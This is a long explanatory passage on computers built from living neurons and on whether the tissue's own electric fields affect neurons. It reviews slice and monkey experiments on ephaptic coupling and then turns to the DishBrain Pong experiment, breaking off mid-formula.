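# Computers built from living neurons and the electric fields of their tissue

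## Neurons, electric fields and computers built from living cells

A biohybrid system is a device in which living cells and electronics exchange signals to perform a task. In systems built for computing, the living part is usually a population of neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, on a chip with many tiny electrodes. An ordinary computer sends electrical pulses to the cells through these electrodes, records how the cells respond, and turns the recording into an answer or an action. Researchers have used such systems to steer robots, to process speech and to play the video game Pong.

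The survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) dates the first prototype to 2000, when a research group connected neurons from a lamprey, a jawless fish, to a mobile robot. Most later groups used neurons from rats and mice. Human neurons became practical with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells returned in the laboratory to a state from which they can develop into many kinds of tissue. The Australian company Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a machine that runs on human neurons, and the Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers experiment over the internet on neural tissue that it keeps alive. According to Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026), Cortical Labs unveiled a small data centre of CL1 units in Melbourne in March 2026 and was building another in Singapore. Bloomberg estimates that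 any challenge to mainstream chips is years or decades away.

People usually compare computers built from living neurons with silicon computers on speed and energy use. The two also differ physically in a way unrelated to performance. Active neural tissue creates an electric field in the fluid around its cells, and this field can in turn affect the cells.

### How a neuron fires

A neuron has a cell body, branching extensions called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. A thin insulating membrane separates the salty fluids inside and outside the cell. Pumps in the membrane use ATP, the molecule that supplies most of a cell's working energy, to move sodium ions out and potassium ions in. The uneven distribution of ions keeps the inside of a resting neuron at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside, according to the medical reference StatPearls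 (2026).

Inputs from other cells can make the inside of a neuron less negative. If the voltage reaches a threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The inside swings to about +40 millivolts. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage drops slightly below its resting level before returning to it. This event is called an action potential, and a neuron that produces one "fires". The action potential travels down the axon because the current at each stretch of membrane brings the next stretch to its threshold. For a short time afterwards, the cell cannot fire again.

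The axon ends at a synapse, the junction with the next cell. In a chemical synapse, the most common kind in mammals, the arriving action potential lets calcium into the axon's tip, which triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The neurotransmitter crosses a gap less than 50 nanometres wide and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, which open ion channels. Depending on the transmitter and the receptor, this pushes the receiving cell towards its threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). The transfer takes roughly 0.5 to 1 millisecond, according to StatPearls (2025). Some neurons also have electrical synapses, or gap junctions, in which protein channels join two cells and let current pass directly between them. This physical connection between two particular cells is different from the effect of an electric field, which reaches whatever lies in the surrounding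 fluid, although people sometimes confuse them.

The "neurons" of machine learning are simplified versions of biological neurons that add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review with co-authors from Cortical Labs, cites an attempt to reproduce the input–output behaviour of one pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. This took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers, but one hidden layer was enough when the contribution of a single receptor type was removed.

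### From membrane currents to an electric field

When an excitatory synapse opens its channels, positive ions flow from the surrounding fluid into the cell. From the outside, that spot is a current sink. Charge does not pile up inside the cell, so an equal current leaves through the membrane elsewhere, at a current source. Current flows through the fluid from source to sink, closing the loop. Because the fluid has electrical resistance, this current produces small voltage differences within it.

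The extracellular potential is the voltage at a point in this fluid, relative to a distant reference. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) defines the electric field as the negative spatial gradient of that potential, or how steeply and in what direction the voltage falls. Its unit is the volt per metre, equal to a millivolt per millimetre. A tissue's endogenous field is the one it produces itself, as opposed to one an experimenter applies from outside.

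A simple formula gives a sense of scale. For a current *I* from a single point in a uniform medium of conductivity σ, the potential at distance *r* is

*V* = *I* / (4πσ*r*).

Obien, Deligkaris and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, use the point-source formula to relate a cell's current to the voltage at an electrode. For a current of one nanoampere and a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a common value for grey matter, the potential at 50 micrometres is about 5 microvolts and the field is about 0.1 volts per metre. Doubling the distance halves the potential and cuts the field to a quarter. A real cell's potential is weaker than this at a distance because every current sink comes with a source of opposite sign, and the two partly cancel. Buzsáki and colleagues note that the potential of such a pair, called a dipole, falls with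 the square of the distance.

How much of the field remains after this cancelling depends on anatomy. If the return current leaves the cell close to the synapse, little can be measured outside. *Site-dependent shaping of field potential waveforms* explains that a synapse on a thick main dendrite sends its return current further along the cell, which produces a stronger dipole. In a population, the dipoles of thousands of elongated cells standing side by side add up when inputs arrive at the same level and the same moment, while the dipoles of cells that point in all directions largely cancel.

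An electrode in the fluid around the cells records the sum of the electrical signals nearby, which analysts usually split by frequency at about 300 hertz. The part above this cutoff contains spikes, the signals that single action potentials produce outside the cell (many authors also use "spike" for the action potential itself). Obien and colleagues report that spikes are tens to hundreds of microvolts high, last less than two milliseconds, and can be detected within about 100 micrometres of the cell. The part below the cutoff is the local field potential, or LFP.

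Action potentials involve the strongest currents a neuron makes, but synaptic currents contribute more to the LFP. Action potentials are so short that those of neighbouring cells rarely coincide, while synaptic currents last longer, overlap and sum. The LFP therefore mainly reflects the inputs that a population receives, as *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* also states, and spikes reflect the output of a few cells close by. However, slow calcium spikes, which last 10 to 100 milliseconds, can add a good deal to the LFP, and so can many neurons firing together.

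Buzsáki and colleagues call the term "local field potential" a "regrettable malapropism" because the quantity is a potential, measured in volts, and not a field. One electrode measures a potential against its reference, so an experimenter has to compare potentials at different places to estimate the field in the tissue.

The field is more than a by-product, because a membrane responds to the voltage difference between its two sides and so can be affected by changes in the fluid outside the cell as well as changes inside. Neuroscientists call the influence of neurons on one another through the field, without synapses, ephaptic coupling. Nothing so far shows that this influence is large. According to *LFPy*, a paper on a program that simulates extracellular potentials, the fluid conducts well, which typically leaves neighbouring cells electrically decoupled, and voltage differences within it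 are about a hundred times smaller than those across a membrane.

### Cultures, organoids, slices and whole brains

A neuron culture is the simplest of the living preparations. A laboratory spreads separate neurons over a surface, where they connect at random and form a thin sheet without the layers of a cortex. The culture has no senses or body, and its only inputs are chemicals in the fluid and pulses from the electrodes. Cultures vary widely in size, and sources disagree about the size of the one in the CL1. Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*, on the machine's launch, gives 800,000 neurons, while Schottlender and colleagues list about eight million. Flat cultures remain the most common choice for computing, and they suit flat electrode chips well because all the cells lie close to the surface.

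A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of neural tissue that stem cells form largely by organising themselves. Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, describe organoids from Johns Hopkins University that measure less than half a millimetre across, hold fewer than 100,000 cells and are about one three-millionth the size of a human brain. Other groups have grown organoids of 3 to 5 millimetres and kept them for more than a year. Besides neurons, an organoid can contain glia, the brain's supporting cells, including those that wrap axons in insulating myelin. In the Johns Hopkins organoids, about 40 per cent of axons had myelin, compared with about 50 per cent in the human brain. Some organoids develop layers that resemble those of the cortex.

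Organoids do not have the brain's division into regions or its long-range circuits, and most have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from outside and reach a depth of only about 0.3 millimetres, so the core of a larger organoid dies. A ball of tissue also makes poor contact with a flat chip. FinalSpark's platform has eight electrodes for each organoid.

Physiologists cut a slice, usually a few tenths of a millimetre thick, from an animal's already developed brain and keep it alive in oxygenated fluid. The slice retains the layers, the mix of cell types and much of the local wiring that grew in the animal, but the cut severs long-range connections and ends all sensory input. Patel and colleagues count slices, along with cultures and organoids, as "wetware", or living material for computing. Many cells in a slice lie parallel to one another, so findings about electric fields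 in a slice may not hold for a culture whose cells are arranged at random.

A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons in specialised regions, along with glia and a blood supply, and it constantly exchanges signals with the body. No biohybrid computer comes close to it in number of cells or in organisation.

### One cycle of a biohybrid computer

Technicians make the CL1's neurons from the skin or blood cells of adult donors. They reprogram these cells into stem cells, turn the stem cells into neurons, and place the neurons on a microelectrode array, a chip whose electrodes can both record from the cells and stimulate them. Over time the neurons grow synapses and begin to fire spontaneously. They need warmth, nutrients, the right mixture of gases and waste removal for as long as the machine runs.

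Each cycle of computing starts with encoding, the translation of an input into pulses. Software might represent an object's position by which electrodes it activates and the object's distance by how often they pulse. It can also use the precise timing of pulses. Coding by rate tolerates noise but carries little information per second, because averaging the pulse rate takes time.

The pulses change the voltage across nearby membranes, which makes some neurons fire, and their activity spreads to others through synapses. This stimulation works through an electric field, but the machine applies that field, so the effect is not evidence about the field that the cells generate themselves. Recording immediately after a pulse is difficult because the pulse is a thousand to ten thousand times larger than the signals of interest. Obien and colleagues show an example in which a neighbouring electrode's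 amplifier was unusable for about four milliseconds. Software or special circuits have to remove the disturbance.

The readout, or decoder, then turns recorded activity into an output. It might count spikes at two groups of electrodes and turn a robot left or right depending on which count is higher. Before counting spikes, researchers usually filter out everything below about 300 hertz. Obien and colleagues explain that the LFP counts as biological noise for this purpose. The electrodes are also sparse. Schottlender and colleagues list 59 for the CL1, so with 800,000 neurons there are more than 13,000 cells per electrode.

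In a closed loop, the cells' output changes the task, and the result returns to the cells as new stimulation. For example, if the cells steer a robot, they receive different pulses when it hits a wall than when its path is clear. In an open loop, the result isn't fed back to the cells. One open-loop method, reservoir computing, trains only a readout of the cells' response, not the cells themselves.

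The living part changes from cycle to cycle. Stimulation strengthens some synapses and weakens others, which allows the system to learn but also makes it drift. The cells also eventually die, and Schottlender and colleagues give lifespans of up to six months for those in the CL1 and two to twelve weeks for those on FinalSpark's platform.

### The field gap

Digital chips are full of electric fields too. Engineers build nearly all such chips from field-effect transistors, switches in which a voltage on one terminal creates a field that opens or closes a path for current. Chip designers rely on the field inside each transistor but try to suppress unwanted fields between components, where a changing voltage on one wire can disturb the signal on its neighbour, an effect called crosstalk. They space wires apart or shield them, and they let circuits settle before using the result. The logic also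 treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so a small disturbance doesn't change the answer, while a disturbance large enough to flip a bit counts as a fault.

Two conventional chips with quite different layouts can run the same program and give identical outputs. In neural tissue, the position and orientation of the cells determine the electric field, which may shift when a cell fires. The field gap is this difference between neural tissue, whose fields act back on its cells, and conventional chips, whose fields have no such effect on their computation.

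Simulating neurons on a chip does not obviously remove the difference. *LFPy* describes a two-step calculation, first of the currents across the model neurons' membranes, then of the potentials those currents would produce outside the cells. The potentials do not alter the currents. A programmer could add feedback from the potentials to the currents, but the computed field would still be a set of numbers in memory, while the real fields in the chip would depend on the arrangement of its circuits.

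Computers built from living neurons contain real cells, but a sheet of randomly oriented neurons lacks the structure of a cortex, and a decoder that counts spikes discards the slow signal. The first question is therefore whether these computers keep the tissue's electric field and whether the field contributes to what they do. If it does, the next question is whether such a field requires living tissue, or whether an engineer could build a device without cells in which fields act back on the parts that produce them.

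Some theories hold that conscious experience is, or depends on, the brain's electromagnetic field. If one of them is right, a neuron culture or an organoid that keeps its field might have a claim to moral status that a conventional computer doing the same task would lack. Something has moral status if its interests count in their own right.

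## How the brain's own electric fields act on neurons

Researchers have studied how neurons' electric fields affect other neurons for about ninety years, and for much of that time most neuroscientists thought the effect unimportant. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026) traces the term "ephaptic" to Angelique Arvanitaki, who worked on giant squid axons lying side by side. Activity in one axon could evoke a response in its resting neighbour 2 to 5 milliseconds later. Researchers now use the term more widely. *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues, 2011) applies it to any effect that voltages and fields in the surrounding fluid have on a cell's membrane voltage.

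Ephaptic coupling is distinct from synapses, gap junctions and diffusion. Active neurons release potassium and neurotransmitters such as glutamate, which can diffuse through the fluid and excite nearby cells. Diffusion is slow but needs no synapse, so an experimenter who has cut the synapses still has to rule it out.

The electric field inside a brain is quasi-static, which means it follows the currents that produce it with almost no delay. It fades with distance from those currents and does not travel away from them as a radio wave would. This is because the brain rhythms in question vary fewer than about 100 times a second, and at that rate an electromagnetic wave in tissue would be hundreds of metres long, far longer than the brain.

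### From field to membrane voltage

When a neuron one millimetre long lies along a field of 1 volt per metre, or 1 millivolt per millimetre, the fluid at one end of the cell is 1 millivolt more positive than the fluid at the other. Current flowing through the inside of the cell evens out part of the difference there, so the voltage across the membrane changes by different amounts along the cell. At the end where the fluid is more negative, the inside becomes less negative relative to the fluid, which moves that end closer to firing and the opposite end further from it.

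Ruffini, Salvador and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain*, use a simple approximation for the change at the end of a long, straight fibre:

Δ*V* = *λE* cos *θ*.

Here *E* is the strength of the field, *θ* is the angle between the field and the fibre, and *λ* is the polarisation length, which expresses how strongly the cell responds. Ruffini and colleagues cite measured responses of 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts for each volt per metre, which correspond to polarisation lengths of 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres. With the higher value, a field of 1 volt per metre along the cell gives

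0.2 mm × 1 mV/mm = 0.2 mV.

A resting neuron needs about 20 millivolts of depolarisation to fire. This field supplies 1 per cent of that when it runs parallel to the neuron's long axis, so it would have to be about a hundred times stronger to fire the cell by itself. The effect halves when the field is at 60 degrees to the axis and disappears at a right angle.

If a neuron is already receiving strong input, however, a small change in voltage can alter when it fires. Anastassiou and colleagues give the example of a cell whose input takes 100 milliseconds to raise its voltage by the last 10 millivolts before threshold. The voltage climbs by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond, so an extra 0.5 millivolts from a field makes the cell fire 5 milliseconds earlier. The 0.2 millivolts of the earlier example would make it fire 2 milliseconds earlier.

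These pushes are no larger than the random fluctuations within a single cell. Anastassiou and colleagues put the internal noise of this type of neuron, excluding its synapses, at 0.2 to 0.4 millivolts, and synaptic input adds much more. But internal noise varies independently from cell to cell, whereas a field can push thousands of cells in the same direction at once. Averaged over 10,000 cells, independent noise of 0.3 millivolts shrinks to 0.003 millivolts, while a shared push of 0.2 millivolts stays the same size. If the cells also excite one another through synapses, each one that fires early makes others fire early too. Ruffini and colleagues suggest that this kind of amplification explains why networks respond to fields that hardly affect a single neuron.

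### Why the cells have to line up

The point-source formula in the previous section also gives the potential of a single neuron's dipole. If *d* is the distance between the cell's current sink and its source, and *r* is a much larger distance to the place of measurement, the two potentials combine to give

*V* ≈ *Id* cos *θ* / (4π*σr*²),

where *θ* is now the angle between the cell's axis and the direction of measurement. Doubling the distance cuts the dipole's field to an eighth, so a field that spans millimetres needs many cells acting together.

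If 10,000 identical dipoles point the same way and are active at the same moment, their combined strength is 10,000 times that of one. If they point in random directions, the total is typically only about 100 times that of one, because it grows with the square root of their number. A randomly arranged culture can therefore produce a much weaker field than a piece of cortex with the same number of neurons.

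The cortex is well suited to producing a strong electric field. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015) describes a cell whose main dendrite rises from layer 5 of the cortex and ends in a tuft of branches in layer 1. These cells lie side by side, roughly perpendicular to the cortical surface. Their shape makes them both strong sources of electric fields and sensitive to fields along their length.

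Active human cortex has a dipole density of 0.16 to 0.77 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre, according to measurements cited by Ruffini and colleagues. The voltage change across a wide, flat sheet of dipoles equals this density divided by the conductivity. With a density of 0.5 and their grey-matter conductivity of 0.4 siemens per metre, the change is 1.25 millivolts. Over a cortex 2.5 millimetres thick, this gives a field of about 0.5 volts per metre. The field is much weaker outside the active patch. In their simulation of a cortical fold, the field was about ten times stronger in the wall containing the active cells than in the facing wall, a few millimetres away at most.

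Alignment matters for axons too. Unlike *LFPy*, some newer simulations let the potential outside a cell alter the cell's currents. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) solves for the fluid, the membrane and the inside of the cell together. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* simulated 100 parallel axons in the spinal cord and found that their spikes became less synchronised without the ephaptic term in the equations. The effect depended on the axons firing regularly and having similar structures.

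### Applied fields in brain slices

The easiest way to test whether neurons respond to a weak electric field is to apply one. In *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) used slices of ferret cortex that produced a slow oscillation on their own. In this rhythm, which also dominates the cortex in deep sleep, nearly all the neurons alternate between activity (the Up state) and silence (the Down state).

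The review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* reports that constant fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the oscillation, mainly by shortening the Down states. Alternating fields entrained the oscillation, pulling it into step with their own rhythm. This entrainment depended on the field's strength and frequency, and it made the Up states more regular when the applied frequency matched the slice's own. Fröhlich and McCormick also replayed field waveforms recorded earlier in living animals, which strengthened the rhythm.

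All of these fields were set in advance, whereas a brain's own field changes with the activity that produces it. Fröhlich and McCormick therefore connected the slice to electronics that measured its activity and applied a field based on it in real time. The applied field added to the slice's own field in one version and opposed it in the other, and both versions changed the network's activity. This is the study's best evidence that a field can form a feedback loop with the neurons that produce it. However, the electronics supplied part of the loop, so the experiment did not show how much the slice's own field affects the neurons by itself.

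Anastassiou and colleagues studied single cells in slices of cortex from rats 14 to 18 days old. They blocked the main types of synapse with drugs and placed up to twelve fine glass pipettes in and around large pyramidal neurons. One pipette outside the cell, 50 to 150 micrometres from the cell body, delivered a weak alternating current. Others measured the voltage inside the cell and just outside it, so the researchers could subtract the outside voltage from the inside voltage to get the true membrane voltage. Earlier experiments had usually applied a uniform field between two plates and measured the outside voltage at a single point further from the cell.

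The fields averaged between 0.74 and 5.9 volts per metre and changed the membrane voltage of cells that were not firing by less than 0.5 millivolts. For example, a field of about 3 volts per metre changed it by 0.16 millivolts. This response is weaker than the 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts per volt per metre cited above, perhaps because the field from a pipette fades along the length of the cell.

The researchers then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the action potentials but not their number. At one cycle per second, even the weakest field, 0.74 volts per metre, made the cells fire more often at a particular phase of the field's rhythm. At 30 cycles per second, only the strongest field, about 5.6 volts per metre, had a significant effect. In another experiment, the same slow field drew four neighbouring neurons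 towards the same phase with their synapses blocked.

A field's effect on a whole network depends on both its strength and its frequency, and it does not always increase synchrony. *Network Desynchronization with Sine Waves* describes experiments that applied alternating fields of 0.3 to 8 volts per metre, at 0.05 to 10 hertz, to 37 cortical slices. Different combinations of strength and frequency produced different patterns of activity, and some broke up the slices' synchronised rhythm.

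*Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports a study of patients with electrodes inside the skull. The researchers passed current through the scalp during sleep and found no effect. Even the strongest current, 2.5 milliamperes, produced at most 0.16 volts per metre between the recording electrodes. They concluded that their fields may have been about ten times too weak, and said that the brain's own fields reach 1 to 2 volts per metre in some rhythms.

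| Field (V/m) | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Highest measured field from current through the scalp; sleep rhythms did not follow it | *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* |
| 0.5 | Applied field at which the rhythm of ferret cortical slices began to change | Fröhlich and McCormick |
| 0.74 | Applied field that shifted spike timing at 1 hertz | Anastassiou and colleagues |
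| 1–2 | The brain's own field in the hippocampus during theta rhythms and in the cortex during slow oscillations | *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* |
| Under 5 | Usual range of the brain's own fields | Anastassiou and colleagues |
| 5.6 | Applied field needed to shift spike timing at 30 hertz | Anastassiou and colleagues |

The brain's own fields are strong enough to affect slow rhythms, at least where cells line up and act together. The evidence that they affect fast rhythms is much weaker. An applied field differs from a natural one in shape and timing, so it may not have the same effect even at the same strength.

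### Waves that cross a cut

A more direct test uses only fields the tissue itself produces. An experimenter cuts a slice in two, severing every synapse and gap junction between the halves, and checks whether activity in one half still affects the other.

*Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang, Shivacharan and colleagues, 2019) describes slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory whose main neurons form a dense, orderly row. The waves travelled at about 0.1 metres per second and continued when the researchers blocked chemical synapses or gap junctions. Applied electric fields no stronger than the tissue's own could alter or stop the waves. The waves also crossed a complete cut through the slice when the two halves were close together. Hunt and MacIver give the widest gap crossed as 400 micrometres.

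The waves travel at 0.1 metres per second, or about 10 milliseconds per millimetre. A field spreads almost instantly, but each group of cells takes time to respond to it. A commentary that Bownds (2019) quotes in *New form of neural communication at a distance* attributes the waves to slow calcium spikes in the dendrites, which depend on NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor. On this account, the field of one group of cells sets off calcium spikes in the next group, whose field then acts on the group beyond.

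This effect is stronger than the one Anastassiou and colleagues found, since their fields changed the timing of spikes without causing any. The two results are compatible if the hippocampal cells were already close to producing a calcium spike. According to Technology Networks' *Discovering a New Form of Communication in The Brain*, reviewers at the *Journal of Physiology* demanded further experiments before they would accept the hippocampal paper. The researchers write in Physiology News that they kept designing experiments to disprove their claim and failed. In a later study, *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, a laser started waves of 5 to 50 hertz in six hippocampal slices, and these also crossed a complete cut at about 0.1 metres per second.

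*Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment on slices of visual cortex, which produced slow oscillations at about one cycle every four seconds. The researchers cut each slice through all its layers and left the two halves touching. The halves then oscillated independently. To control the timing, the researchers released tiny puffs of glutamate on one side, and each puff triggered an Up state. Electrodes across the cut recorded the response at an average of 4.3 per cent of its original size. It measured 6.7 microvolts 1.5 millimetres from the source and 3.5 microvolts at 3 millimetres.

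The researchers used two controls to test whether this signal was an electric field. In five slices, they put a thin sheet of Teflon between the halves to keep out glutamate and potassium. The signal still appeared on the far side, at 9 per cent of its original size. Rebollo and colleagues report that this did not differ significantly from the result without Teflon (*P* = 0.06), although a two-sided sign test on five slices cannot give a value below 0.0625. The direction of the difference is more informative. Teflon should have weakened a signal carried by drifting chemicals, but the signal was, if anything, larger with Teflon than without it.

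The other control used tetrodotoxin (TTX), a poison that blocks sodium channels and so stops action potentials. The researchers applied it to intact tissue on the same side as the glutamate puff and compared the signal there with the signal across the cut, at the same distance from the source. The signal averaged 11.6 microvolts in the silenced tissue and 18.6 microvolts across the cut, not a significant difference in nine slices. When they also silenced the tissue across the cut, the signal there remained. The electrodes were therefore recording a voltage that spreads without local neurons firing.

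The signal's decay with distance was also consistent with an electric field. Across ten recording positions, its strength was inversely proportional to distance raised to the power of 2.1, close to the inverse square expected of a dipole. The bell-shaped curve expected of diffusion fitted the measurements badly.

Rebollo and colleagues changed how often they triggered Up states on one side of the cut and watched the natural rhythm on the other, to find out whether the field affected the neurons there. In one slice they raised the rate on the first side from 0.28 to 0.66 hertz and then lowered it to 0.33. The other side went from 0.43 to 0.77 hertz and then to 0.23. Its rhythm changed in the same direction each time but did not match the frequencies, and on average it took about 17 seconds to adjust. The researchers detected such an effect in 10 of 16 slices. In those ten, the size of the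 change on one side accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the change on the other. This figure leaves out the six slices with no detectable effect, so it overstates how closely an average slice would follow.

Finally, to test whether alignment mattered, the researchers turned one half of the slice upside down, so that its upper layers lay beside the lower layers of the other half. The voltage still spread across the cut, but changing the rhythm on one side no longer changed it on the other. This is the most telling result in the study, because a field's effect on a cell depends on the field's direction, whereas the diffusion of chemicals should not depend on which way up the tissue lies. However, the researchers tried to shift the rhythm in only three inverted slices. Since 6 of the 16 upright slices had not responded either, three failures in a row would occur by chance about one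 time in twenty.

The size of the field is harder to explain. Between 1.5 and 3 millimetres from the source, the potential fell by about 3 microvolts, a field of only 0.002 volts per metre. Fröhlich and McCormick needed a field more than two hundred times as strong to change the rhythm of a slice. Cells right beside the cut would have been in a much stronger field, and the field along their dendrites may have differed from the field along the layers. Rebollo and colleagues also reproduced their results in a computer model in which connections between neurons amplify a very small change in voltage. Such amplification is therefore possible, but the experiment did not measure it.

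### Lashley's metal and Koch's heartbeat

The best-known experiment against a role for electric fields dates from 1951, when the psychologist Karl Lashley and colleagues put metal pins and strips of gold foil into the visual cortex of monkeys. Metal conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have diverted the currents on which a field depends. The monkeys' vision did not suffer, and Lashley's group concluded that electric currents of the kind proposed by field theory were "not an important factor in cerebral integration". Hunt and MacIver blame this study for decades of neglect of the subject.

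Hunt and MacIver reply that the relevant fields are quasi-static and permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface could not have removed them. But by their own description some of the metal was in the cortex, and a conductor distorts a quasi-static field near it. A better reply is that the distortion is local. Away from the metal, neighbouring cells could still affect one another, and a shift of a few milliseconds in the timing of some spikes might not show up in a test of whether a monkey can see. Lashley's result counts against the idea that vision depends on one undisturbed pattern of current across the cortex, but it provides little evidence about coupling over a millimetre or less.

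Besides reviewing the history, Hunt and MacIver advocate the view that fields may help to explain consciousness, and Hunt has developed a field theory of it. They call the work of Chiang and colleagues "definitive", but Chiang and colleagues claimed only a mechanism "consistent with ephaptic coupling".

The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a co-author of the 2011 experiment with twelve pipettes, has a different objection. In an interview quoted in *Fields or firings* (Hunt and Jones, 2023), he compares brain rhythms to the sound of a beating heart. A doctor can use the sound to diagnose disease, but nothing suggests that the body uses it. A brain's electric field could likewise be a by-product that is useful to the scientists who record it but has no function in the brain. Koch holds that over the times relevant to consciousness, from 5 to 500 milliseconds, neurons affect one another mainly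 through action potentials and synapses. He regards the influence of the field on firing as an open question.

Hunt and Jones answer that stimulating the brain with outside fields can change a person's experience, which they think would be unlikely if the brain's own fields had no effects. This does not follow, because the brain's own fields could be too weak or too disorganised to have much effect even though neurons respond to outside fields. Some methods, such as magnetic stimulation, use fields strong enough to make neurons fire.

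The slice experiments are a better answer because they show that fields of natural strength can change the timing of spikes. Koch knew this from his own work and still doubted that the effect has a function. He also told Nautilus that he had doubts about the statistics and the size of the effect in the work on hippocampal waves. Rebollo and colleagues, working in another laboratory, later found an effect across a cut in a different part of the brain, which partly addresses these doubts. Slice experiments cannot show whether a working brain depends on such effects.

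### Evidence from working brains

Researchers can't cut the synapses in a living animal and leave its behaviour intact, so they have to separate the field's effect by analysis. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, attempted this with recordings from two macaque monkeys. Each monkey saw a target in one of six places, remembered it for 750 milliseconds and then moved its eyes to where it had been. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded the local field potential in two connected areas that help control eye movements, the frontal eye fields and the supplementary eye fields.

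Pinotsis and Miller fitted two models to the recordings from the memory period. In the first, neurons affected each other only through their connections. The second added feedback from the electric potential outside the cells. The model with feedback explained the recordings better for four of the six target positions in the frontal eye fields, but for only two in the supplementary eye fields. Pinotsis and Miller attribute the failures to overfitting, because in those cases the model predicted implausibly large effects of the field, up to six times the original activity. They may be right, but the comparison still supports ephaptic coupling only in some conditions.

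Pinotsis and Miller then used a second method, Granger causality, which tests whether knowing one quantity improves the prediction of another. Researchers normally use it to predict the future from the past, but because a field acts almost instantly, Pinotsis and Miller applied it across space. The field at some positions along the electrode array helped to predict neural activity at the next position, with scores of about 6 to 8, while the scores for predicting the field from neural activity were below 0.1. They concluded that the field guides the neurons more than the reverse.

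The method does not support a conclusion this strong. Pinotsis and Miller estimated neural activity by fitting the model without feedback to the recordings, and then calculated the electric field from that estimate. They did not measure the field or the membrane voltages directly. Their formula uses membrane voltages along the whole patch of cortex to calculate the potential at each point. The calculated field at one position therefore contains information about activity at the next, and could help to predict that activity even if real fields had no effect on neurons.

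Pinotsis, Fridman and Miller (2023) acknowledge in *Cytoelectric coupling* that nobody knows whether the brain's fields are a by-product, and that their effects are hard to isolate in a living animal. A stronger test would be to weaken or reverse the field in a working brain without changing the synapses, and then check whether behaviour changes. Fröhlich and McCormick did a small-scale version of this test when they applied an opposing field to their slices.

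## Neuron cultures trained to play games

A neuron culture on a chip is easier to test than a working brain because experimenters control every signal that reaches it and can run the same task with no cells on the chip. Several groups have used these advantages to find out whether a dish of neurons can learn.

In closed-loop learning, feedback changes the cells in a way that improves their performance. To show this, an experiment needs a score that rises over time. The rise has to depend on the feedback, so it should vanish if the experimenters withhold the feedback or deliver it regardless of what the cells do. The score should also collapse if they remove or silence the cells, since otherwise the software may be playing the game. Ideally, the software that translates between the task and the cells stays fixed, because if it adjusts itself during play, it can raise the score even if the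 cells never change.

Schottlender and colleagues credit Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom with the first demonstration of feedback-driven learning in a cultured cortical network, in 2001. Shahaf and Marom stimulated the cells until a chosen electrode recorded the response they wanted, then stopped. Over repeated trials the response came sooner. In the same year Thomas DeMarse and colleagues gave a culture a simulated body, which they called a neurally controlled animat. Patterns of spikes moved the animat around a virtual space, and the cells received pulses that depended on what happened to it there. The experiment was stronger evidence that such a loop could work than that the animat improved at anything.

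### How DishBrain plays Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected neuron cultures to a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Some cultures contained about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos, and others about a million human cells grown from stem cells. The paper uses "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a usage that other researchers dispute.

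The cells grew on a chip with 26,400 electrodes. The software recorded from 1,024 of them and stimulated through eight. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of the eight pulsed. The pulse rate rose steadily from 4 a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 a second when it reached the paddle's side.

Kagan and colleagues divided the rest of the recording area into four regions, two for "up" and two for "down". Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in each pair and moved the paddle in the direction of the more active pair. Cultures rarely fire evenly across a chip, so the software scaled the counts to keep the paddle from racing to one side. The software had no trained weights. The arrangement of the regions prevented the ball's signal from moving the paddle the right way just by spreading to nearby electrodes.

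When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes stimulated the cells together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times, then four seconds of no stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The idea that random pulses could teach neurons comes from the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's co-authors. In this theory, a living system behaves as if it had a model that predicts its sensory input. The surprise of an input *s* is

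−ln *p*(*s*),

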